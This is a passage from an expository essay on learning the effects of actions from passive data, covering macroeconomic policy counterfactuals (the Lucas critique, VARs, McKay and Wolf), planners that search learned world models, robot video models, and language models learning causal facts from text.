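The invented clinic could run into this problem too. Suppose doctors have always judged severity from patients' descriptions, and patients have had no reason to exaggerate. The clinic then announces that it will treat everyone who reports severe illness and no one else. If all the mildly ill patients start reporting severe illness, the recovery rate of treated patients in the "severe" group will rise from 50% to 70%, although the treatment works exactly as before. A model that had correctly adjusted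 for reported severity would now give wrong forecasts.

The effect of a policy can also depend on how widely it is applied. Suppose an engineer tests a self-driving car that always stops for pedestrians, choosing the test streets at random. One car will hardly change how people cross the road, so the trial correctly measures the effect of having one such car in a city. If a whole fleet follows the same rule, pedestrians may learn that they can step out whenever they like. The trial would not show this, even though its result was unconfounded.

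## How economists draw policy counterfactuals from historical data

Governments kept asking economists about new policies after Lucas published his critique, so economists needed methods that account for how people react to a policy. Some built models of how people make decisions. Others kept their statistical models but used them only for policies close to past ones. A more recent method combines the measured effects of several past policy surprises to predict the effects of a new policy rule.

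### Models built from people's decisions

Most structural models of whole economies are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. In these models, households decide how much to work, spend and save, and firms decide how much to produce and what to charge. Their decisions follow from preferences, technology, budgets and expectations about the future. Random shocks hit the economy, and solving the model gives the prices and quantities at which everyone's plans are compatible. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes how economists extended these models by adding prices that adjust slowly, limits on borrowing, and differences in wealth between households.

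A DSGE model has a separate equation for the policy rule. To study a new rule, an economist replaces that equation and solves the model again. do(action) also replaces one equation, but it leaves the others unchanged. In a DSGE model, people's spending and pricing decisions change along with the rule, and only the preferences and technology behind them stay fixed.

In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) describe how researchers usually measure the effects of a policy shock, build a DSGE model that reproduces them, and use the model to try out new policy rules. The answers are robust to the Lucas critique if the model is right, but the researchers have to commit to one set of equations.

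The supposedly fixed parameters may also change with policy. For example, many models fix how slowly firms adjust their prices, but firms might reprice more often if a new policy brought high inflation. Estrella and Fuhrer's tests raised similar doubts about simple models that assume people are forward-looking.

### Vector autoregressions

Sims (1980) objected to the large models of the 1970s for a different reason. He called the assumptions their builders used to separate cause from effect "incredible", though he accepted that the models were useful for forecasting and policy analysis. A typical assumption was that some variable affects only one side of a market. Bad weather in Brazil reduces the supply of coffee, so an economist might use it to estimate how buyers respond to a higher price. But as Christiano explains in an account of Sims's work, buyers who hear about the weather would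 stockpile coffee before the price rises, so the weather affects demand too.

Sims proposed using vector autoregressions (VARs), which predict each variable from the recent past of all of them:

y(t) = B₀ + B₁ y(t−1) + … + Bₚ y(t−p) + u(t).

Here y(t) is a list of variables, such as output, prices and the interest rate, the B terms are numbers estimated from data, and u(t) contains the forecast errors. A VAR in this form is a purely predictive model. Suppose output and the interest rate both turn out higher than forecast. The central bank may have raised the rate because output was strong, or something else may have raised both. The VAR's forecasts are the same in either case, just as Models A and B of the clinic produce the same records.

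To estimate the effect of a rate rise, an economist has to isolate policy shocks, the part of the rate's forecast error that does not come from the central bank's usual response to the economy. Leeper and Zha (2003) did this in *Modest policy interventions*, using a six-variable vector autoregression on US data from 1959 to 1998. They assumed that output, consumer prices and unemployment do not react to interest rates within the same month, and that the Federal Reserve cannot yet see that month's figures for them. Under these assumptions, output falls soon after a surprise tightening, but consumer prices take about a year to fall noticeably.

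### Modest interventions

Leeper and Zha asked how far a planner could depart from past policy before a vector autoregression (VAR) became unreliable. In their theory, the central bank switches at random between slow money growth, about 3% a year, and fast growth, about 13%. People know about both policies but cannot see which one is in force, so they infer it from recent money growth. A VAR captures the direct effect of a policy surprise, with these beliefs held fixed, but misses any further effect from a change in beliefs.

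They simulated two interventions of the same total size, both starting when people were 98% sure that the slow policy was in force. The first was a surprise of two-thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years. By the end, people were only 4% sure of the slow policy, and their changed expectations had reduced output by nearly 4%, which cancelled the direct gain. The second was a surprise of eight standard deviations in each of the first four months. People quickly became almost certain that policy had changed, but they returned to their old beliefs when the surprises stopped, so the effect of changed beliefs was very small after four years. The effects of small, persistent departures from past policy can therefore be harder to predict than those of large, brief ones.

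The result depends on how much the possible policies differ. When Leeper and Zha based the policies on US data, with money growth of 6.4% and 9.4% a year, even the persistent intervention hardly changed people's beliefs.

They proposed a modesty statistic, which is an intervention's direct effect divided by the usual standard deviation of such effects. An intervention is modest if the statistic stays well below 2. In September 1990, for example, the Federal Reserve's main interest rate was 8.20%. Holding it there for four years would have required a long series of surprises, because the Federal Reserve would normally have changed the rate as the economy changed. In absolute value, the statistic for this plan is 7.1 for output, 4.5 for prices and 6.7 for unemployment, so the VAR's forecasts for it are unreliable.

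A brief tightening, to 8.70% in October and 8.95% for the next three months, gives values below 1.5. Compared with the Federal Reserve's actual path, it still raises the predicted chance of a recession in 1991 from 27% to 53%. It also raises the predicted chance of inflation staying below 5.5% in both 1992 and 1993 from 36% to 57%.

The statistic is only a warning sign. It can be large even when people don't change their beliefs, and it can miss a problem if they already doubt that the current policy will last. It also offers little help to a planner who wants to adopt a new rule and have people notice.

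### A new rule from old surprises

McKay and Wolf show how to work out the effects of a new policy rule from policy surprises that happened under the old one. Their key assumption is that policy affects people's behaviour only through the expected path of the policy instrument, such as the interest rate, so people react the same way whether that path comes from a rule or from one-off departures from a rule.

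A small invented economy shows how this works. Energy costs have jumped. If the central bank keeps the interest rate at its normal level, as it usually does, inflation will be 5 points above target this year and 2 points above it next year. Past surprises have shown two things:

- An unexpected one-point rise in this year's rate lowers this year's inflation by half a point and does not affect next year's.
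- An announcement now that next year's rate will be one point higher lowers inflation by half a point in both years, because people cut their spending as soon as they hear it.

If r₁ and r₂ are the rates this year and next year, in points above normal, then

inflation this year = 5 − 0.5 r₁ − 0.5 r₂

inflation next year = 2 − 0.5 r₂.

The central bank is considering a rule that sets the interest rate at twice the number of points by which inflation is above target. For next year, the rule requires r₂ = 2 × (2 − 0.5 r₂), so r₂ is 2 and inflation is 1 point above target. For this year, it requires r₁ = 2 × (5 − 0.5 r₁ − 1), so r₁ is 4 and inflation is 2 points above target.

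Nobody has tried this rule, but a four-point surprise now and an announcement of a two-point rise next year would lead people to expect the same path of rates as the rule would. If McKay and Wolf's assumption holds, people would then behave as they would under the rule.

An older method, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, needs only the first kind of surprise and imposes the new rule through a new one each year. This year, people still expect next year's rate to be normal, so the rule requires r₁ = 2 × (5 − 0.5 r₁), which gives a rate of 5 and inflation of 2.5. This inflation forecast is half a point too high because people in the calculation do not expect next year's rate rise.

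| | Rate this year | Rate next year | Inflation this year | Inflation next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| New rule, expected from the start | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| New rule, imposed by a fresh surprise each year | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |

McKay and Wolf prove the general result for economies that continue without end. Let x be the path of outcomes such as output and inflation, z the path of the policy instrument, and ν a set of policy shocks that people learn about at the start. Some of these shocks change policy immediately, and others are news about policy at later dates. The tables Θₓ and Θ_z contain the measured effects of each shock on x and z at every date. The paths under the new rule are

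x(new) = x(old) + Θₓν and z(new) = z(old) + Θ_zν,

with ν chosen so that the new rule holds at every date.

The proof relies on the equations for private behaviour containing the path of the instrument but not the rule. These equations therefore hold on the new paths, as they would after any combination of policy shocks. The new rule also holds, because the economist chose ν to make it hold. If only one pair of paths satisfies both the private equations and the new rule, that pair must be what would happen under the new rule. A suitable ν always exists in this case. At each date, it is the gap between what the old and new rules prescribe along the new paths. The economist does not need to know the equations for private behaviour or even the old rule.

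McKay and Wolf tested the method in a simulated economy whose households differ in wealth. Using new surprises of only one kind gave the wrong paths for output and inflation. Adding shocks announced one period ahead brought the paths closer to the correct ones, and using the full set of shocks reproduced the correct paths.

### Where the method applies

The method assumes that the private economy is linear, so doubling a surprise doubles its effect, and a surprise has the same effect in a boom as in a slump. This can be a reasonable approximation when a new rule changes how the central bank responds to ordinary ups and downs. McKay and Wolf consider it less suitable for policies that change the economy's long-run state, such as a new inflation target. The method would therefore be a poor guide to a move from 2% to 6% inflation, the policy that went wrong in the invented economy described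 earlier.

The assumption about expected paths can also fail. If the central bank knows things the public does not, people may treat a rate rise as news about the economy, and their interpretation will depend on the bank's rule. Effects measured under one policy then do not carry over to another, as with Lucas's sellers, who respond less to surprises when inflation is more variable.

A rule may also allow more than one future for the economy, because people's expectations can be self-fulfilling. The method then finds one of these futures, but not necessarily the one that would occur.

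### With only a few measured shocks

In principle, the method needs a measured shock for every date at which policy could change, but economists have evidence on only a few such shocks. McKay and Wolf therefore choose the combination of these shocks that comes closest to satisfying the new rule. They still use only shocks that people learn about at the start, so no later surprises distort expectations.

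Suppose researchers in the two-year economy have measured only the effect of surprise changes in this year's rate. The best they can do is raise this year's rate by 5 points, which satisfies the rule this year. Next year, inflation is 2 points above target and the rule calls for a rate of 4, but the rate is back at 0. The researchers can see this failure, unlike a hidden confounder. Their one measured surprise would have been enough if it had raised the rate by one point this year and half a point next year, because four times that surprise gives the required rates of 4 and 2.

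McKay and Wolf applied the method to the US using two well-known series of monetary policy shocks. The series by Romer and Romer (2004) mostly reflects short-lived changes in interest rates, while the one by Gertler and Karadi (2015) reflects more gradual changes. The question was how the economy would have responded to a harmful shock to investment technology if the Federal Reserve had followed each of five other policies. The results were as follows:

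- **Keeping output at its normal level.** This would have required much larger rate cuts and led to persistently higher inflation. Output would have stabilised only after a couple of quarters.
- **Responding strongly to both inflation and output.** This would have meant smaller rate cuts, with somewhat lower output and inflation later on. The calculated path followed the rule fairly well, except for a couple of quarters.
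- **Keeping total spending in the economy (nominal GDP) on target.** The shocks could reproduce this policy very accurately, and the results were similar to what actually happened.
- **Giving equal weight to output and average inflation.** The best policy that the two shocks could produce differed very little from the actual one.
- **Holding the interest rate fixed.** The method failed here. Even in the best combination of shocks, the rate fell by too much, especially early on.

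These checks show how closely a calculated path follows a rule, but they can't confirm the predicted output and inflation, since nobody can observe what would have happened. The results are also as good as they are partly because the investment shock is short-lived. To study responses to a more lasting disturbance, economists would need evidence on announcements about policy far in the future.

### Work published in 2026

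If two methods agree on the measured effects of policy shocks, they should also agree on the counterfactuals built from those effects. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, proves this for vector autoregressions (VARs), linearised structural models and local projections (which use a separate regression to predict an outcome at each future date). The proof assumes linearity and that policy affects private behaviour only through its expected path. Whether the shocks are identified correctly therefore matters more than the choice of forecasting model.

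Wang sees uses for both ways of imposing a policy. Fresh surprises are most believable for short periods and moderate changes, while a path announced at the start requires measurements of more shocks. In an example that uses fresh surprises, the Federal Reserve starts raising rates in November 2021 instead of February 2022. Inflation falls further, but economic activity also contracts more deeply and for longer.

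The measured effects are also only estimates, and Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, study how a planner should allow for this uncertainty. They compare a planner who treats the best estimates as exact with a Bayesian planner, who considers the whole range of plausible values. In simulations based on US data, the Bayesian did better for at least 95% of the parameter values tested. The first planner's median regret was almost 8 times the Bayesian's when policy worked through fresh surprises, and 3 times when planners announced the policy path in advance.

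They also asked what the Federal Reserve should have planned at the start of 2006 for the next two years. The Bayesian method recommended raising rates and then lowering them part of the way back. The recommendation based on best estimates changed shape, and even direction, depending on whether the policy came as a series of surprises or as an announcement.

### Learned models of simulated economies

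Researchers have recently begun to build economic world models, which Mi and colleagues define as an agent's internal representation of how an economy works. They consider such a model difficult to learn from data alone because behaviour changes with policy, the effects of a decision can take years to appear, and few datasets follow households, firms and markets together. They therefore used a structural model for the economy as a whole and trained its households to imitate real ones.

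The model's forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 were within 0.8% of the actual figures. In a simulated epidemic, GDP was 10.29% higher when language models used the model to compare tax policies before choosing one than when they chose directly. This gain was simulated, so it does not show that the policies would work in a real economy. The model's households also imitate behaviour under past policies, the kind of behaviour that Lucas warned could change.

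Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tested whether learned world models still work after a change of policy. No real economy can provide the correct answers for such a test, so Xu used DSGE models to generate the data. The resulting benchmark, DSGE-Gym, covers eight simulated economies, the largest a 230-variable model from the European Central Bank. (The paper also gives the number of environments as ten, and the three untested ones it lists would make eleven.)

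Xu trained each world model on 5,000 periods under one policy with ordinary-sized shocks. Each model then predicted the next period from the current state and the upcoming shocks. On new data of the same kind, the errors were only 0.004 to 0.08 standard deviations. When the shocks were five times larger, the errors rose to as much as about 40 times their normal level. More flexible models generally did worse. In a basic economy with 11 variables, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had an error of 3.8, compared with 0.25 for a linear regression.

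Xu then trained the same types of model on the same amount of data, but generated it with a wider range of shocks and under four other policies. The transformer's error for extreme shocks in the basic economy fell from 3.8 to 1.5. Its errors after a policy change were as follows:

| Policy change | Error after training on one policy | Error after training on several |
|---|---|---|
| Higher, more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
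| More generous unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Lower costs for new firms | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Stronger response to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Interest rates that respond to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Stronger response to inflation, European Central Bank model | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Errors fell sharply in the first four cases, where the new policy moved the economy into unfamiliar conditions. Xu summarizes the reduction as 10 to 280 times across model types, though the detailed results for cheaper firm entry reach about 670 times. In the other three cases, the economy stayed close to familiar conditions, so there was little error to remove.

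These results do not show that the models can predict the effects of a policy they have never seen, because the wider training data included the policy that Xu tested them on. The policy rule was not an input to the models either, so a planner could not use them to compare two rules. The models only had to predict one period ahead after someone else had changed the policy.

The DSGE model also generates both the extra training data and the answers treated as correct in this experiment. If a real economy worked differently, a world model trained this way would learn the DSGE model's mistakes, and the benchmark could not reveal them. Xu acknowledges this risk and notes that the experiment does not separate the value of economic theory from the value of more varied data. Separating the two would require a comparison with equally varied data from a source without the theory.

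Xu also tested a linear approximation of the correct DSGE model. Under extreme shocks, its error was 0.80, about twice that of a small neural network. Even the right theory can predict poorly if economists linearise it around normal conditions and then use it far from them. This is a reason for caution about methods that assume linearity, including McKay and Wolf's.

### Recognising experiments in the record

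The data behind McKay and Wolf's results are passive, but they include policy moves that the economy did not cause, which are close to experiments. Interest rates alone do not show which moves these were. To identify them, Romer and Romer used records of the Federal Reserve's intentions and removed the part of each rate change that the Fed's own forecasts could explain. Gertler and Karadi used jumps in financial markets around the Fed's announcements.

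A predictor trained only on interest rates, output and inflation would mix such surprises with the central bank's ordinary responses to the economy, so a planner could mistake a correlation for an effect, as in the clinic. A predictor that also had meeting records and market prices could separate the two, but this would still require a justification for treating certain policy moves as unrelated to the state of the economy.

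Predicting the effects of a rule that nobody has tried requires a further assumption, such as McKay and Wolf's restriction that only the expected path of policy matters. In their work, economists supplied both the shocks and this restriction. A predictor might learn similar assumptions from economics papers, but data on interest rates and output alone would not be enough to determine whether those assumptions were true.

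The historical record may also lack the right experiment. Nakamura and Steinsson observe that the natural experiments economists find are rarely exactly the ones a policy question requires. For instance, McKay and Wolf's two series of shocks could not reproduce a fixed interest rate.

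## What happens when a planner searches a model trained on logged data

A planner takes the action with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick actions that the model overrates. A model can therefore predict well on average and still lead to bad decisions, even if no confounder distorts its data. A few large errors are enough, and they are most likely for actions that the data barely cover.

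Suppose a robot can push a block in ten common ways, each worth 60 points on average, and in some rare ways worth only 40. The model's forecasts are right on average. But they miss by about 2 points for the common pushes (one standard deviation) and by about 20 for the rare ones, because the training data contain so few of them. If the errors follow a bell curve, more search has these results:

| Rare pushes considered | Average forecast for the best-looking rare push | Chance that the planner picks a rare push | Average regret |
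|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | 12% | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 71 points | 74% | 15 points |
| 100 | 90 points | almost 100% | 20 points |

The best-looking common push has an average forecast of 63 points, so a planner that considers ten rare pushes will usually find one that looks better. The usual remedy is to score actions pessimistically. Subtracting one standard deviation from each forecast reduces the planner's chance of picking one of the ten rare pushes from 74% to 18%. But the planner has to know how large the errors are, and it may reject a rare push that really is better.

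*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, the study of counterfactual collapse, counted such failures in a simulated kitchen. With a model trained mainly to reconstruct images, 31.5% of failures came from plans with a high predicted value and a low actual one. The share fell to 18.4% with the best alternative and to 9.7% with the paper's own training objective, which separates the predicted futures of different actions. However, that objective used outcome labels from the simulator's hidden state. The paper did not test the other models with these labels, so the labels may explain part of the improvement.

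### A limit on regret

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, ask when a planner can rely on a world model that generates a video of each action's result. They start from a limit on the planner's average regret:

regret ≤ ε × ‖α* − α‖ + average of [û(best action) − û(planner's choice)].

ε is the typical size of the model's errors in predicting how good an outcome will be, measured on data like its training data. It excludes any error that is the same for every action in a scene, because such an error doesn't change how the actions rank. α is how often the planner takes an action divided by how often the behaviour policy took it, and α* is the same ratio for a planner that always takes the best action. The double bars denote the typical size of the difference, measured as its root mean square over the training data. Both ratios can be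 very large for actions that are rare in the logs, so the formula depends on support.

In the last term, û is the utility the model predicts. A planner that always takes the action with the highest prediction gives up no predicted utility, so this term cannot add to its regret. Kim and colleagues' main planner deliberately stays close to the behaviour policy, so it may choose an action with a lower prediction, and the term can then be positive.

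Suppose the model's typical error is 2 points, and the planner takes the action with the highest prediction when another action is really the best. The regret is then at most 2√(1/p + 1/p*) points, where p and p* are the chosen action's and the best action's shares of the logs. If each makes up half of the logs, the limit is 4 points. It rises to about 20 points if the shares are 99% and 1%, and to about 63 points if they are 99.9% and 0.1%. If one of the actions never occurs in the logs, there is no limit.

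The formula assumes no hidden confounding. In the invented clinic without data on severity, a model that forecasts 58% recovery with treatment and 70% without it makes no measurable error on fresh records. Doctors treated half of the patients, so support is also ideal. The formula would give a regret of zero, but the planner's actual regret is 15 percentage points.

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) calculates the size of the error from a hidden confounder in linear systems with Gaussian noise. The error grows with the strength of the confounder's influence on the outcome, and later steps can amplify, reduce or cancel it.

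### Thin support and absent support

Nobody knows the best action in advance, so Kim and colleagues compare the planner's choice with each alternative. They take the predicted advantage of the planner's choice over that alternative and subtract an allowance for model error and limited support in the data, calculated from ε and the ratios. A decision passes if no alternative with adequate data could beat it by more than a small tolerance.

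Their main test used a simulation of Language-Table, a task in which a robot pushes a block to a target. The test scenes required actions other than the behaviour policy's default, and the researchers varied how often the training data contained such actions. They measured regret on a scale from 0 for the best available action to 1 for a random one. The 22% of decisions that passed the check had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others.

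Video quality was a poor predictor of regret. When Kim and colleagues instead selected the 22% of decisions whose generated videos best matched the real ones pixel by pixel, regret was 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. Within any single model, pixel-level accuracy was unrelated to regret.

Part of the check's success comes from distinguishing well-covered datasets from poorly covered ones. It passed 37% of decisions when a quarter of the training clips showed non-default actions, but only 4% when 0.5% did. The rank correlation between the check's score and regret was −0.67 overall and −0.40 among the decisions of a single model, so the check is still useful within one model, but less so.

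The researchers then compared remedies. Reweighting makes rare actions count for more in training, so the model fits them better. They could also average more simulated rollouts per action, or run new trials and retrain the model. These are the average regrets across four settings (two simulated pushing tasks, a simulated kicked ball and real robot video):

| Remedy | 25% non-default clips | 5% | 0.5% |
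|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Reweighting only | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| More rollouts only | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| New trials only | not used | not used | 0.44 |
| Remedies chosen by the check | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Reweighting worked best when support was sparse but not nearly absent. In simulated Language-Table with 5% non-default clips, it reduced regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and to 0.14 when the researchers also gave more weight to the actions the planner favoured. With 0.5%, there were too few of these clips to reweight, and regret stayed between 0.72 and 0.73 whatever the weights. The amount of support needed varied between tasks. Even with 0.5%, reweighting reduced regret by 0.23 for the kicked ball and by 0.13 on real robot video. In one pushing task, it increased regret where support was better, because it made the estimates noisier.

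More search did not make up for missing data. With 5% non-default clips, considering 128 actions instead of 16 reduced the reweighted model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18. With 0.5%, the ordinary model's regret went from 0.75 to 0.77 after the same change.

New trials were the most effective remedy when the logged data contained almost no examples of the relevant actions, but the benefit depended on which actions were tried. In simulated Language-Table, adding 300 clips of the missing actions reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29. The same number of extra clips from the old behaviour policy reduced it to 0.38, as did trying the actions about which the model was most uncertain. Trying the actions that the model ranked best reduced it to 0.34. The results for real video are less certain because the researchers could not carry out actions that the robot had not taken and had to use a separate model to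 score them.

### Predicting what an action changes

Most of the next camera image will be the same whatever the robot does, so a model can predict it well without learning much about actions. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in latent world models, which predict a compressed description of the next scene instead of its pixels. In a simulated task with an arm and a cube, planning tended to work better with models that had lower prediction error, but the rank correlation was only 0.50.

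Chen and colleagues got a better guide to planning success by training a small network to guess the robot's action from the descriptions of the scene before and after it. The network's accuracy on real transitions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success. The test takes a few seconds per model and needs only logged data. But because the network sees the starting scene, it could guess the action without any information about the action's effects if the behaviour policy nearly always does the same thing in the same scene.

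They also tried the guessing network on the transitions that each model predicted. For some models, a network trained on the predictions could easily recover the actions from them but failed on real transitions. A model receives the action as an input, so its output can contain a trace of the action even if it predicts the consequences incorrectly. Training a model to make actions recoverable from real transitions raised planning success in the cube task from 74% to 84%. Doing the same for predicted transitions raised it only to 78%. In two easier tasks, both kinds of training helped about equally.

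A simulator allows a more direct approach. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) save the simulator's complete state, including its random numbers, and run it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action such as doing nothing. Because both runs use the same random numbers, the difference between the two futures is the effect of the action in that exact situation. Resani and Shi train the model to predict both futures and the difference between them.

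Resani and Shi retrained an existing world model on 10,000 pairs of futures from a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They compared it with a control model trained on both futures of every pair but never on the difference between them. Training on the differences reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4%, measured in the model's compressed descriptions. Since both models had the same interventional data, the gain came from how the training used those data.

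The gain was smaller on other actions. For new actions drawn from an expert's usual behaviour, the error fell by 11.2%. For the few that moved the block, the error in its predicted movement was 3% higher than the control's. When the researchers trained on natural sequences of expert actions instead, this error fell by 13.5% on similar sequences. Models trained from scratch in another simulator also predicted effects better, but their forecasts of the scene as a whole had errors more than 50% larger than the control's. Retraining an existing model avoided this increase in error.

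Better predictions of effects did not lead to better plans. When Resani and Shi added this kind of training to an existing planner, its success rate stayed within 3 percentage points of the original. The method also requires a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. A real robot can repeat a push, but the block will never start in the same position and face the same disturbances, so differences between real trials are noisy and may be biased.

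### Actions mistaken for evidence

A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts each item in a record from the items before it. If the records show an expert at work, one could use the model as an agent by having it predict the expert's next action and then carrying out that action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can go wrong.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, treats this choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty. The real chance is one half:

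P(prize | box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

A planner that relied on the model's forecast would calculate that it gains nothing by paying for a hint about where the prize is. Language models can make the same mistake with their own output. In another of Ortega and colleagues' examples, a fast-food chatbot states a guess that cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own statement as evidence that they are.

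The remedy is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions, so that only the observations that follow them change its estimates of hidden facts. Under broad conditions, its behaviour then converges to the expert's. But this requires knowing what causes what, which the recordings alone can't show. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the recordings would look the same and the model's certainty would be justified. The problem does not arise if the model observes everything that guided the expert, just as recording severity solved the clinic's problem.

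A related mistake is to choose a good result and take whatever action usually came before it. Decision transformers, which are sequence models trained on records of actions and total scores, work this way. Engineers give them a high target score and carry out the action they predict. Suppose one action always earns 60 points, while another earns 100 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. Every score of 100 in the records came from the second action, so a model given a target of 100 will always choose it and average 10 points instead of 60.

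*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) described this failure. Its solution was to group similar records and use each group's average score as the target, so that luck averages out. The gamble in the example would then count as a 10-point choice. Later work on the problem includes *Dichotomy of Control* (2022), which separates what an agent can control from what it cannot, and *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (2023).

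This mistake can happen without a confounder. In the example, a planner that computed the average result of each action from the records would find the right answer. Ortega and colleagues show that a hidden cause makes the problem worse, because setting a goal then also creates false evidence about the situation. The robot planners described next compare the predicted results of different actions with the goal, so they avoid conditioning on success.

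### Passive video and a little robot data

Despite these problems, planners have controlled real robots using models trained mostly on passive video. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the model predict a compressed description of what was missing. They note that the model's predictions at this stage do not directly account for the effects of an agent's actions.

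A second network was then trained to predict how the scene changes when a robot arm moves, using less than 62 hours of recordings in which people operated the arm by remote control. The recordings included failed attempts. Without further training, the system worked on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the data. It moved the gripper to within 4 cm of a target, and could pick up objects and place them elsewhere when given pictures of the goal and of two intermediate steps.

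All these data are passive in the broad sense, but the setting is favourable because nothing in the scene reacts to the planner's policy, as with the falling cup, and the camera shows much of what guided the operators. The planner also replans after every movement, so it can correct small errors before they build up. Assran and colleagues limited the search to movements of about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in the data.

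Predicting compressed descriptions also makes search faster. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), this system plans each action in about 16 seconds, while a planner that generates video takes about 4 minutes under similar conditions.

A successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), combined 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot with a model pretrained on video. This was over 100 times as much interaction data as its predecessor used, though some of it came from simulators. The planner received only a picture of the final goal. With the largest model, a real arm succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it elsewhere. A system that imitates demonstrations and follows written instructions did better at picking and placing (53%) but never succeeded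 at lifting. This comparison is rough because the two systems differ in their training and in how people specify the goal.

Prediction error was a good guide to planning success in simulated tasks where the arm could move straight towards the goal. When an obstacle stood in the way, the link was weak, and some smaller models outperformed larger ones. Zholus and colleagues had trained the models to predict only two steps ahead from their own predictions. When they extended this to ten steps in the final phase of training, larger models again did reliably better. Prediction error was a weaker guide in tests by Chen and colleagues, possibly because they also varied the training objective, while the models in Zholus and colleagues' tests differed mainly in size and training length.

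Zholus and colleagues also found that their models were close to the lowest error achievable with the available data. They expect further progress to depend on more, and more varied, interaction data rather than on larger models alone.

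## Whether records of other people's experiments are enough

Unlike video and robot logs, written text can record why someone acted, whether a treatment was assigned at random, what failed, and what the writer thinks caused the result. Because text includes trial reports, the causal hierarchy theorem does not rule out a language model learning the effects of actions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that reading about an experiment in a scientific paper does not make its data observational.

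An ordinary sentence can supply the information that is missing according to the theorem. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a loophole. They use the correlation between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel laureates it has. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. Each rich country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and a separate 50% chance of having many laureates, while poor countries have neither. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, 50% therefore have many laureates. These figures don't show what would happen if a country were made to eat more. But if the data also include the sentence "wealth causes both, and chocolate has no effect on laureates", then a randomly chosen country made to eat a lot of chocolate would have a 25% chance of having many laureates, the same as the share among all countries.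 For a model that learns from text, this sentence is one more observation, but its content is about interventions.

A reported result may also be false. Suppose a reader gives Models A and B of the invented clinic equal odds, then finds a report of a trial in which a coin toss decided who was treated and the treated patients did better. If such reports get the direction of the effect right three times in four, the probability of Model A rises to 75%. The predicted recovery rate rises from 64% to 67% for treating everyone and falls from 62.5% to 58.8% for treating no one. Three independent reports that agree would bring the rates to 69.6% and 55.5%, close to the true 70% and 55%.

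Reports that repeat one another would add much less, and the literature contains many errors. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large replication project that found similar success rates in economics, education, business, sociology and political science. This is why Scientist AI would treat most reports as claims to be weighed.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

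An agent can also learn from records of experiments how to run experiments and use the results. Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent only to imitate recordings of an expert at work on small systems of five variables, A to E. The causal links differed between recordings. The expert first set each variable in turn and saw what changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used those experiments to choose the best action.

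In the training systems, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test systems, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent found this new link through its experiments and used it, and its reward was close to the best possible. If it had only memorised which variables matter, it would have ignored D. Its choices matched the expert's strategy much better than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whatever had produced the highest value of E. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent experimented correctly even on sets of variables for which it had seen no experiments.

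The recordings included the experiments themselves, covered many different systems and were practically unlimited in number. The systems were small and had no feedback loops. The expert also had no private information, since it relied on experimental results that the agent could see too. Ortega and colleagues' imitator goes wrong because its expert already knows which box holds the prize. Most importantly, the agent learned how to investigate from passive data, but it still had to intervene in each new system to learn the facts about it, because watching was not enough.

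Written explanations helped in a harder game with objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In one set of recordings, the rewarded object always stood out in all three ways, so the recordings could not show which feature mattered. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to predict explanations as well as actions. The agents later chose objects by whichever feature their explanations had mentioned, such as shape or texture. The explanations resolved the ambiguity in the recordings, as a textbook could for Models A and B, but a wrong explanation would have misled the agents.

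Lampinen and colleagues also turned the game into text for Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. They gave it four worked examples, and in each one the feature that mattered was one of the same two. It could then experiment and choose correctly when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

### Repeating causal facts and deriving new ones

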